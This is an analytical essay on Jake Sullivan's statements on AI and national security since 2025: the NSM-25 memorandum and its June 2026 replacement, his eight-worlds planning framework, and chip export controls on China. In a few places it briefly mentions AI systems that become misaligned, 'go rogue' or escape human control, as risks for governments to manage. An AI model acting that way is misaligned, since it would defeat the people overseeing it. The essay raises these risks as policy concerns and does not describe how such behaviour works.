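# Jake Sullivan on AI, AGI and national security since leaving office in 2025

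## What did Sullivan do about AI in office, and what became of it?

Jake Sullivan was United States National Security Advisor, the president's chief aide on foreign and defense policy, throughout Joe Biden's presidency, from January 2021 to January 2025. He had earlier advised Biden on national security during Biden's vice presidency and worked under Hillary Clinton as a senior State Department official. As National Security Advisor, he helped lead the design of the export controls that kept the most advanced AI chips from China, and he oversaw a presidential memorandum on how the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments should use AI.

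Sullivan is now the Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order at Harvard. In his Harvard Kennedy School course on AI policy and geopolitics (IGA-550), students compare how the United States, China, the European Union, the Gulf states and others try to benefit from AI and contain its risks, and they debate the choices in the roles of the officials who have to make them. Sullivan and Jon Finer, his former deputy, also host *The Long Game*, a Vox Media foreign policy podcast that began in the fall of 2025. In Semafor's *Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer on trading the Situation Room* (2026), Sullivan said that explaining to a general audience why things like chip controls matter had sharpened his thinking more than it had reversed his position on any issue.

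His main statements on AI since leaving office are these:

- August 2025: a long podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*.
- January 11, 2026: an essay on the dangers that Washington and Beijing share, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.
- January 27, 2026: *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration.
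- February 9, 2026: a television interview with Walter Isaacson, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026).
- March 1, 2026: an interview on China policy, The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026).
- May/June 2026: *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* on technological competition with China.
- October 5, 2026: a public forum at Harvard, which two student reporters covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

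### The vocabulary

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Sullivan often calls it "powerful AI." Superintelligence is AI that far outpaces humans, and Sullivan uses the word for a system that can also improve itself repeatedly, finding new capabilities as it goes. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from advanced chips in data centers.

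A lead at the frontier can erode through distillation, in which a developer trains a less capable model to imitate a more advanced one by using the advanced model's outputs. Sullivan told PBS that American labs call this a big problem because it lets Chinese companies follow a new American model fairly quickly. A lead can also go to waste without diffusion, the spread and everyday adoption of AI systems. Much of what Sullivan says about the American government reflects his worry about diffusion.

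Sullivan uses two phrases to describe policy toward China. "Small yard, high fence" is his rule for export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods abroad. He told The Wire China that the yard is small because it holds only high-end technologies with deep national security uses, and the fence is high because the restrictions on them are strict. "Managed competition" is the wider policy, under which the United States competes hard and indefinitely while using diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict.

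### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). His executive order on AI a year earlier had committed the administration to writing it. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the think tank CSIS. Sullivan presented it the same day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He spent most of the speech explaining why it is hard to make policy for AI.

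Part of the difficulty was how quickly AI advanced. Sullivan said that by 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work with microscopes and x-rays. Four years later, Google DeepMind had released AI predictions for hundreds of millions. While an agency was planning for an AI application, the application could look fundamentally different in six weeks.

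Sullivan said AI stood out even more for how little anyone knew about where it was going. He had spent four years asking lab executives, engineers, researchers and civil society groups what to expect next, and they disagreed. Some thought capabilities would keep growing exponentially and might transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, so the real work was applying existing systems. Sullivan called this degree of uncertainty unprecedented and declined to bet on either camp. He said his job was to make the government "ready for every scenario along the spectrum." He and Feldman later turned that stance into a planning method, the eight-worlds framework, which combines the answers to three yes-or-no questions about AI into eight possible futures.

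Private companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI, whereas government money and purchasing had shaped nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the Internet from early on. Sullivan welcomed this up to a point, because American companies gave the country a security lead and taxpayers did not have to carry the whole cost of training. But private development left officials responsible for a technology they did not control. He returned to the subject in February 2026, when he told PBS that the government used to be in the driver's seat and was now "very much in the passenger seat." He said the companies were a huge national asset but also a risk, since a few firms answering to shareholders might not serve the public interest.

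The memorandum's orders addressed these worries fairly directly. Biden told the intelligence agencies to make foreign theft and espionage against American AI companies a top priority, and told agencies across the government to warn the companies promptly about cyberattacks and spies. The national security agencies were to protect the supply chains for advanced chips, and immigration officials were to speed up visas for people working on emerging technologies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to use the newest commercial models soon after release, share computing resources to cut costs, and propose ways of working with AI and cloud companies that were not their usual contractors. According to the National Law Review, a working group would address problems with buying AI. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, would lead on testing methods. Sullivan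 asked Congress for money in the same speech, since the president could not fund all this alone.

The White House's companion document, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the limits. It sorted uses of AI by their risk to human rights, privacy, safety and international norms, among other things. It prohibited some uses and classed others as "high-impact." Agencies had to meet minimum standards of risk assessment for high-impact uses and keep monitoring the systems, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Military uses had to stay within a responsible human chain of command.

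Sullivan argued that such rules would not slow the country down. Officials hesitate to use a system they lack confidence in, he said, so rules that establish confidence speed up adoption. His example was the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. He was still using the example sixteen months later on PBS, when Isaacson asked why the government should not simply get out of the companies' way.

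### His verdict in August 2025, and the replacement of June 2026

Seven months into Donald Trump's second term, Sullivan told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that the new administration "has not discarded" the memorandum. He also thought its diagnosis still held. The United States led at the frontier, by a debatable margin, but was "behind the curve" in putting AI to work for national security. He said that brilliant people inside the Pentagon saw the promise and the danger but ran into cultural, bureaucratic and institutional obstacles that only White House pressure could overcome. He saw some evidence of such pressure from Trump's staff. He also more or less admitted that his own record was part of the problem. When Labenz remarked that White House staff still seemed to have no ChatGPT or similar tool at work, Sullivan conceded the disconnect and said he had used these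 tools much less in office than he did now.

His biggest concern was that the People's Liberation Army was "better situated" to adopt AI at scale and with speed. He blamed the American lag on the Pentagon's bureaucracy, Congress and the large weapons contractors. In *The Tech High Ground* he added that Beijing keeps no meaningful separation between military and civilian work, so a civilian breakthrough goes straight to the security services. This is a reason to expect faster adoption in China, but Sullivan has offered no measurement of it.

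Sullivan's August 2025 statement about the memorandum's survival went out of date on June 5, 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." That guidance includes the framework of prohibited and high-impact uses.

The administration gave its reasons in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which called NSM-25 outdated and accused it of burdening adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostering dependence on single vendors. The fact sheet identifies no such mandate. The complaint about vendors also seems inconsistent with the 2024 orders, which told agencies to look for ways to work with more kinds of company, although those orders may have done little to change what agencies bought.

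Much of Sullivan's program survived under Trump, who also wants the government to get the newest commercial models quickly. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. He also ordered a plan for adequate computing power across the national security agencies, and partnerships to help AI companies guard their systems, including against distillation. In May 2026, before Trump gave these orders, the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. These agreements are a step toward the adoption Sullivan had asked for, though the Pentagon would still have to change how it works.

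The limits changed more, because Trump's memorandum has no graded list of uses. It bars the national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to set out the details, both due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026.

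Commentators disagreed about how significant this was. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the language on constitutional rights as lip service. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the administration treats both speed and safeguards as requirements, citing its demands that systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Nguyen is right that the testing requirements are substantial, but they concern whether a system works as its operators intend. On what operators may use it for, EPIC is more convincing,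 because a rule against unlawful surveillance adds little to laws that already forbid it.

### The Pentagon dispute and the rules for military AI

That question had already caused a public dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes." When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, as Nguyen recounts, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and the dispute became a legal battle.

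In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan argued that the dispute showed that norms for the military use of AI "have not caught up with its capabilities." He called for a consensus "grounded in law and values" so that the military uses AI ethically and effectively. He did not name the company or side with it or the Pentagon, and he did not specify what the limits should be or who should set them.

Trump's memorandum, which came out soon after the essay, gave the government control of a system once it is in the field. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with waivers of up to a year. Nguyen points out that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive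 branch reading the law for itself, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a permissible use. He thinks Congress should decide, and wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into defense and intelligence legislation.

If Sullivan's consensus is to be written into law, it probably has to go through Congress as well, and he has given good reason to expect a delay. Congress "only tends to react when there are real world impacts," he told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, naming catastrophes, job losses and foreign military advances as the likely triggers. Meanwhile, AI capabilities continue to advance. In the same interview, he said that humans were still involved in operating the drones over Ukraine, but that fully autonomous weapons were now in sight and the American military would have to address them in its doctrine.

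He nonetheless wants the military to move faster on AI. In the essay he says AI is already used in logistics, intelligence analysis, detecting cyber vulnerabilities and identifying targets, and he calls for new ways of buying it, new protocols for teams of humans and machines, and a change of culture. Some of the limits he wants fit this goal better than others. The railroad argument supports testing, since a commander who has seen a system perform reliably will use it sooner, but it doesn't support rules against surveilling citizens or letting a machine decide whom to kill. Those rules remove options, some of which may be militarily useful.

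Sullivan seems to know this. At the Harvard forum in October 2026, he criticized Senator Ted Cruz for arguing that any killer robots should be American and not Chinese. "I do not agree with Ted Cruz that there is a difference," Sullivan said, according to The Harvard Crimson. In the essay, he otherwise insists that safety and speed go together, but he grants that ethical limits, which he still calls essential, will make military competition harder for the United States because its rivals are unlikely to accept the same ones.

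## When does he expect AGI, and how would he prepare for it?

Sullivan does not predict a date for AGI. In August 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to make policy on that basis. Because experts disagreed, he did not consider it inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had given the same reason in his 2024 speech. If such AI did come, he expected it to transform the economy, society and national security, and he ranked it among the most urgent security issues.

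This is a planning assumption more than a forecast. "Distinct possibility" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance, and a government might prepare differently for each. He had sounded more urgent in January 2025, three days before leaving office, when he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. The two statements are compatible, since choices made in those years could settle the outcome even if AGI arrives later.

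### Concrete problems first

Sullivan told Labenz that he thinks in linear, concrete terms and has a hard time with ideas such as recursive self-improvement. He sorts the risks and opportunities of AI into four categories:

- Security: cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and "wonder weapons" in the hands of rival states, against the ways AI could strengthen American defense.
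- Economics: lost jobs and a concentration of wealth and power, against higher productivity and progress on problems such as energy and public health.
- Society: misinformation and alienation, against access for everyone to teachers, doctors and personalized care.
- Existential questions: whether superintelligence ends in disaster for humanity or in something like paradise.

Sullivan thinks the government should act wherever it can reduce a risk or expand an opportunity, and otherwise leave things alone. He works on the first three categories before the existential questions because he found those questions "too imponderable at the moment" and felt less equipped to answer them.

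Labenz objected that this order depends on a timeline. He took seriously *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and thought a leading developer might set off an intelligence explosion within two or three years, with AI rapidly improving itself. On that schedule, a government that began with job losses and misinformation could reach the existential questions too late. Labenz did not press the point very hard, since he admitted he could probably do little himself if the explosion came so soon.

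Sullivan replied that he had read *AI 2027*, shared it widely and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists found it totally credible and others less so. He said work on specific risks would produce policy tools and a deeper conversation between technologists and officials, which would help even if the world was heading toward that extreme case. He also thought consensus would be easier to build on problems that already exist.

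The reply is persuasive for security. An agency that tests models for help with cyberattacks has trained staff and access to the labs, and it could use both to look for signs that a model is escaping human control. The reply is weaker for the other two categories. Better social insurance, which Sullivan also wants, is worth having, but it would not help anyone learn to control a superintelligence. The capacity he wants may also take longer than two or three years to build, since Congress, by his own account, tends to wait for real-world harm before acting.

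Since then he has given the existential questions more weight. In February 2026 he told PBS that the government should guard against AI that becomes misaligned, meaning it acts against human interests. He also included systems that "go rogue" among the risks countries should manage together. In *The Tech High Ground* he named loss of control as a danger of reckless competition.

Sullivan stayed undecided on the pace of progress. Isaacson suggested on PBS that the most likely future was maybe a race to a superintelligence that rivals could not easily copy. Sullivan answered that the heads of major American labs would say this was the world we live in, without saying whether he agreed. He also declined to judge whether large language models can lead to capable robots, or whether that will take "world models," which learn to map their surroundings instead of predicting the next word. He wanted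 the United States to invest in both.

He has been clearer about how much being first would matter. In *AI With a Western Soul*, a February 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sullivan and Finer (2026) asked about the theory that the first country past some threshold gains a decisive strategic advantage. Cowen thought a lead would last two or three years, and that the United States would do little with it before China caught up. Sullivan said he was skeptical of the theory for similar reasons. He then raised its defenders' argument that the leader could use the time to sabotage its rivals' training through cyberattacks. Cowen replied that China could disconnect some of its work from global networks.

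By November 2026, short timelines looked more plausible. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Sullivan had found this kind of process hard to picture. His refusal to rule out 2027 still seems reasonable, but so does Labenz's objection.

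### The eight worlds

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay of January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman made a planning method out of this uncertainty. They argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions about the future, and they bring the assumptions into the open with three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged"? Bounded AI hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged AI may be superb at math or coding and still struggle with judgment.
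- Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Copying is easy if rivals can succeed through espionage, distillation, clever training on older hardware or stolen weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It is hard if a breakthrough depends on chips, data and expertise that rivals cannot readily reproduce.
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate American advances?

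Two possible answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Reach and secure the frontier first, and avoid losing control |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a lone lead and earn other countries' trust |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and harden the country against attack |
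| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Sustain research and get AI into wide use early |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Entrench a comfortable lead and spread the gains |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make trusted systems the global default |

Policymakers start by choosing a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense there. They then look for ways to limit the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, such as World One, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they hedge by identifying which policies would work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong.

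Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each world. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, would test policies against each one. The intelligence agencies would watch for signals, such as the pace of frontier AI progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment, and revise the odds of each world.

The answers matter a great deal for two proposals: a state-led crash program to build superintelligence, and the open release of model weights for anyone to use.

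In World One, the United States might need what the essay calls a Manhattan Project 2.0, with public resources, military-style secrecy and perhaps expanded use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Washington would have to choose between a single developer, which is easier to secure, and several competing labs, which might make faster progress. Releasing model weights openly would defeat the government's effort to protect them from theft.

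The only difference in World Two is that China is not racing, so the case for the crash program mostly disappears. Research spending would stay high, but the United States could slow down to let safety work keep up. It would still guard model weights and share access selectively with allies.

In World Seven, AI is bounded and easy to copy, so secrecy brings little benefit and a secret national project would make little sense. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States may do better to open-source or widely license safe versions of key systems, so that other countries build on American technology before Chinese systems take hold. The United States would still have to keep pace with China.

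Of the eight worlds, the crash program fits only World One, so it depends on a particular answer to each of the three questions. Open release fits Worlds Seven and Eight, so it depends on the first two questions and hardly at all on whether China is racing. Open release is also harder to undo, because nobody can recall published weights, while a government can cancel a crash program with some loss. An official who thought World Seven likely might therefore still hesitate over open release if World One remained a serious possibility.

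### What are the odds?

The method calls for odds, but Sullivan and Feldman give none. Some made-up numbers show what supplying them would involve. Suppose that the chance of superintelligence is 40%, the chance that catching up is hard is 50%, and the chance that China races is 60%. If the three questions were independent, so that the answer to one told you nothing about the others, you could simply multiply:

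- World One: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%
- World Two: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%
- World Seven: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18%

The questions are linked. Sullivan and Feldman write that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. If superintelligence is coming and latecomers will struggle, Beijing has a strong reason to race. Suppose the chance that it races in that situation is 90%. The probability of World One then rises to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%, and that of World Two falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2%. The overall chance that China races can still be 60%, as long as China is less likely to race in the other scenarios.

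So simply multiplying the probabilities would make World Two, in which the United States leads alone, look four times as likely as it is on these numbers. The essay supports the lower figure, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. American policy also changes the odds. Tighter export controls, for instance, can make catching up harder, so officials cannot evaluate them using fixed probabilities.

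Nobody has a good basis for precise odds, and leaving them out lets readers who disagree about the future use the same framework. They may even find that they agree on policy and differ only about which world they expect. But the omission is also partly an evasion, because Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose a base case without choosing one themselves. Without rough odds, an official cannot decide how much to spend on a hedge, and almost any policy looks sensible in at least one world. Sullivan's own policy positions must rest on some view of the odds, and a range for each question would have let readers check it.

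Sullivan told PBS that it was "totally credible" that rivals would find it much easier to follow an innovation than many people expect. This remark and his skepticism about decisive advantage suggest that he leans away from the most extreme version of World One, in which the first country to arrive can never be caught.

The framework's three questions also omit an existential one, whether people could control a superintelligence, though the answer might matter more than who builds it. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within each world. They say that if superintelligence comes within reach, the first question will no longer apply and may be replaced by whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous. The predictions that Croxton reported in November 2026 are a good reason to add that question now.

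Chorev and Predd (2025) had approached the same uncertainty differently in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that July. They pointed out that officials had seen the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms they might take. They thought AI could cause a crisis for Washington within the decade, perhaps within the current presidential term, and wanted practical preparations to begin at once.

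Sullivan and Feldman accept part of this when they tell officials to guard against World One whether or not they expect it. They differ from Chorev and Predd on how far the worst case should guide other decisions. Chorev and Predd's advice works better for contingency plans, which cost little, so it makes sense to write them for the worst case. The eight worlds are a better guide to investment, because a government that spent as if it were in World One, and kept its best models secret, would waste money in World Eight and might lose foreign markets to China.

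### Regulation, the companies and the public

Sullivan's early view of regulation followed from the same uncertainty. In August 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was hard to be "too dictating" when nobody knew where the technology was going. He wanted rules, standards and other tools that Congress or the executive branch could use when necessary. Washington would decide, in careful dialogue with Silicon Valley and the rest of the country, when to use them.

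By the spring of 2026 he was more willing to propose a specific measure. In *The Tech High Ground* he called for standard evaluations of AI systems before release, to find out what makes them work and how they might fail in real use. He did not say whether the tests should be mandatory, who should run them or what should happen to a model that fails.

He defends such measures with the railroad analogy from his 2024 speech. On PBS he added that early trains ran slowly because the railroads lacked proper switching and signaling and laid tracks of different gauges. The analogy is only partly apt, because a common gauge helps every railroad that adopts it, whereas a safety test may delay the company that takes it while mostly benefiting other people. Signaling is a closer match because it prevents crashes. The analogy is decent support for the claim that rules speed up the adoption of AI, but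 it is less relevant to the speed of invention.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar," sees the danger in invention. In June 2026, he said that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sullivan gave a similar estimate at the Harvard forum in October, when he put the lead at about six months.

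How much a delay would matter depends on which world we are in. Losing a few months could matter a great deal in World One, but less where copying is easy, because the lead would be short-lived anyway. Delaying a release also need not delay development, since a lab can work on its next model while others test the current one. Holding back a release slows Chinese companies too, because they distill the models they can use. Sacks's warning is therefore a stronger argument against rules that slow research than against the tests Sullivan proposes. Sullivan also opposes overregulation, but he has not said what he would count as overregulation.

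In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software, only to selected technology and security companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, Sullivan and Finer (2026) discussed the decision in May with Jen Easterly, who led the federal cybersecurity agency CISA under Biden. She said that the limited release gave defenders a head start in fixing flaws, and she expected adversaries to have similar tools within a year. Sullivan mostly asked questions. The case supports the idea that caution before release can help, though no regulation required it.

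Mythos also changed minds in Washington. A speaker in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* called 2025 "kind of a dead year for safety" and said the Trump administration then reversed itself and suppressed a model release. By October 2026 the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards.

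Such a body would have the technical knowledge officials lack, and it resembles the partnership with industry Sullivan favors. But it would give power over the rules to companies whose incentives he distrusts. He and Feldman wrote that many leading labs had staked their money on reaching superintelligence through ever larger training runs, to the detriment of safety and wide adoption. Some labs would rather do this work overseas, where they could find looser rules, cheaper energy and more capital.

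The government cannot tell these companies what to build, but the essay lists ways to influence them, including research grants, tax credits, permits and purchasing. Even publicly calling AI leadership a national priority can shift investment, because companies then expect favorable treatment. These measures mostly encourage companies to build more and would do less to stop one from releasing a dangerous model, so it matters whether Sullivan's tests would be compulsory.

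At the Harvard forum, Sullivan called public distrust of AI "totally logical," according to The Harvard Crimson, because the people building it had warned that it could eliminate large numbers of jobs and cause human extinction. He thought officials should stop assuring people that the benefits will outweigh the harms and instead offer a concrete plan to make AI safe and share the gains broadly.

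The second half of that plan still lacks detail. In *The Tech High Ground* he calls for investment in training, mobility and wage growth, and says workers understandably see AI more as a threat to their jobs than as a tool. In August 2025 he had told Labenz that many people would need better social insurance whatever happened to employment overall, and that he was still wrestling with what AI would do to people's livelihoods and sense of purpose. He has yet to say what that insurance would cover or who would pay for it.

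## Why does he want to keep advanced chips from China?

Sullivan's case for chip controls starts with the large amount of computing power that frontier AI needs. China is short of computing power, and he sees no reason to sell a rival what it most lacks.

### What the Biden administration did

The first Trump administration kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes and which chipmakers need for the most advanced semiconductors. In October 2022 the Biden administration expanded the controls to limit sales of the high-end graphics processors (GPUs) that train frontier models. It also limited sales of the high-end tools for making these GPUs, so that China could not make them itself. Sullivan told The Wire China in March 2026 that China could still buy many kinds of chips for gaming, electronics and other commercial uses.

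The rules had loopholes. One test in the 2022 rules was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed that connection and kept selling China chips that were otherwise powerful. In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, Sullivan conceded to Schneider that the test hadn't made sense and that the administration had to update its rules. Chinese companies could also buy restricted chips through third parties or rent overseas data centers that held them legally, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

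In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, began requiring export licenses for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025, just before Biden left office. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

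Sullivan has more doubts about how he handled chipmaking equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can block sales of foreign goods that depend on American technology, and the administration could have used it to stop allied companies from supplying China. It negotiated with the allies instead, because Sullivan thought coercing them would do more harm in the long run. He admitted to Schneider that China got more equipment as a result, and said he was not sure what the right answer was.

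### The argument, and the size of the yard

Sullivan made his fullest argument to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. He said advanced chips contribute to military and intelligence power, whether they are used in a particular weapons system or to build a very capable general AI, and that China is a serious competitor with the capacity and ambition to overtake the United States. He argued that selling China chips for civilian use only would not work, because Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military under a doctrine called civil-military fusion, and Washington could not enforce a promise about how the chips would be used. China has caught up in several military technologies, he said, but Americans did not give China the jet engine, and he thinks the United States should withhold advanced chips as it would a finished weapon.

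He also gave examples of what worries him about Chinese power. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, China planted malware in American critical infrastructure. In 2019, Beijing pressured the National Basketball Association after a team executive commented on Hong Kong. Sullivan fears that a world running on Chinese AI would give Beijing much more leverage of this kind.

The jet engine comparison omits the main difficulty, which is that the chips used to train a targeting system can also train a medical model. The "small yard, high fence" policy was meant to address this by limiting the controls to a few products, and also to limit retaliation. Sullivan told The Wire China that a narrow list showed Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to, and that China answered with manageable restrictions on materials such as gallium and germanium. He contrasts this with 2025, when China responded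 to Trump's 145% tariffs with much heavier measures.

Sullivan told Labenz that language models made the administration "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard," because a general-purpose model could itself bring a large military and intelligence advantage. He has also said that he was already convinced before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that AI would transform basically everything and that compute was central to it. Both accounts can be true, because high-end chips were in the yard from the start, but the reason for keeping them there broadened from particular military uses to AI capability in general.

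### The objections

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang argues that export controls could help the Chinese technology company Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, the controls push China to make its own chips. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone in Washington considered the controls.

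That explains Beijing's intentions but not the behavior of Chinese companies, which had little reason to buy inferior local chips while they could get Nvidia's. Still, events in 2026 mostly supported Sullivan's view. When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, the H200, Beijing held back most of the imports. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. So China itself is now protecting Huawei's market. Years of American controls may have hardened that policy, but selling more chips would probably not reverse it.

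Labenz raised the possibility that chip controls could push China toward war. The United States cut off Japan's oil before Pearl Harbor, and Japan went to war partly because it thought it was running out of time to act. If chips matter now as oil did then, China might reason the same way. Sullivan answered that people who make this argument also tend to say that the controls don't work, and that the two claims are in tension. He added that denying a rival the best chips is much narrower than a full oil embargo, that China has export controls of its own, and that he had seen no sign of Beijing deciding it must fight.

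The point about inconsistency does not apply to Labenz, who thought the controls would work in the short term. The rest of the reply is good for now, and Beijing's later refusal of H200s strengthens it, since a country that needed chips as desperately as oil would not turn them down. But the reply becomes less convincing as AI advances. If Beijing believed that the United States was about to reach superintelligence and that China could not follow, it could see even a narrow control as an existential threat. Sullivan's own claim about how much is at stake makes the analogy harder to dismiss.

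Sullivan's weakest answer is to the charge that the aim of the controls has grown. Labenz said that their defenders had first wanted to deny China advanced weapons, then frontier models, and now hoped that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He asked at what point America is trying to deny Chinese people their AI doctors. Sullivan said that this was not the goal and that he did not believe it would be the result. He said he didn't know how AI workers fit in, and returned to the importance of reaching powerful AI first.

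He may well be sincere about the goal, but he gave no reason to believe the prediction. A shortage of compute large enough to hold back China's military AI will also leave less for its hospitals and factories, especially if, as he says, nobody can separate military from civilian uses. He also wants the compute advantage for broad purposes, writing in *The Tech High Ground* that a lead in AI would speed up progress in virtually every other domain of science and military power. The controls may therefore have very large economic effects even though they cover few products.

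### Do the controls fit his eight worlds?

In their January 2026 essay, how much Sullivan and Feldman value export controls depends heavily on which world they are describing. In World One, where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability." World Five is the same except that AI stays bounded. There, they still value the controls for slowing China, as long as they don't hinder the deployment of American systems abroad.

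In World Three, where AI reaches superintelligence and is easy to copy, the value of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. They become essentially useless if China has built its own alternative to American chips, but they can still give the United States time if China is copying through distillation or theft. In World Seven, where AI is bounded and easy to copy, the controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases might even hurt the United States in the contest to spread its technology.

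Two months after the essay came out, Sullivan told The Wire China that the H200 belonged inside the "yard" of restricted technologies, and he did not make that depend on which of the framework's worlds we are in. He can defend this within the framework, because the controls can themselves make it harder for China to catch up. Washington can also start selling chips later if the controls turn out to be pointless, but it cannot take back chips it has sold. However, China could build a competitive chip industry in the meantime, which would be just as hard to undo. On balance, the framework supports controlling the best chips, but it justifies much less confidence than Sullivan expresses.

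### The H20, the H200 and what China may buy now

In August 2025 Sullivan complained about a "dissonance" in Trump's policy. The administration's AI Action Plan called for denying China high-end compute, but the administration was letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the Biden-era limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the sales in July, arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

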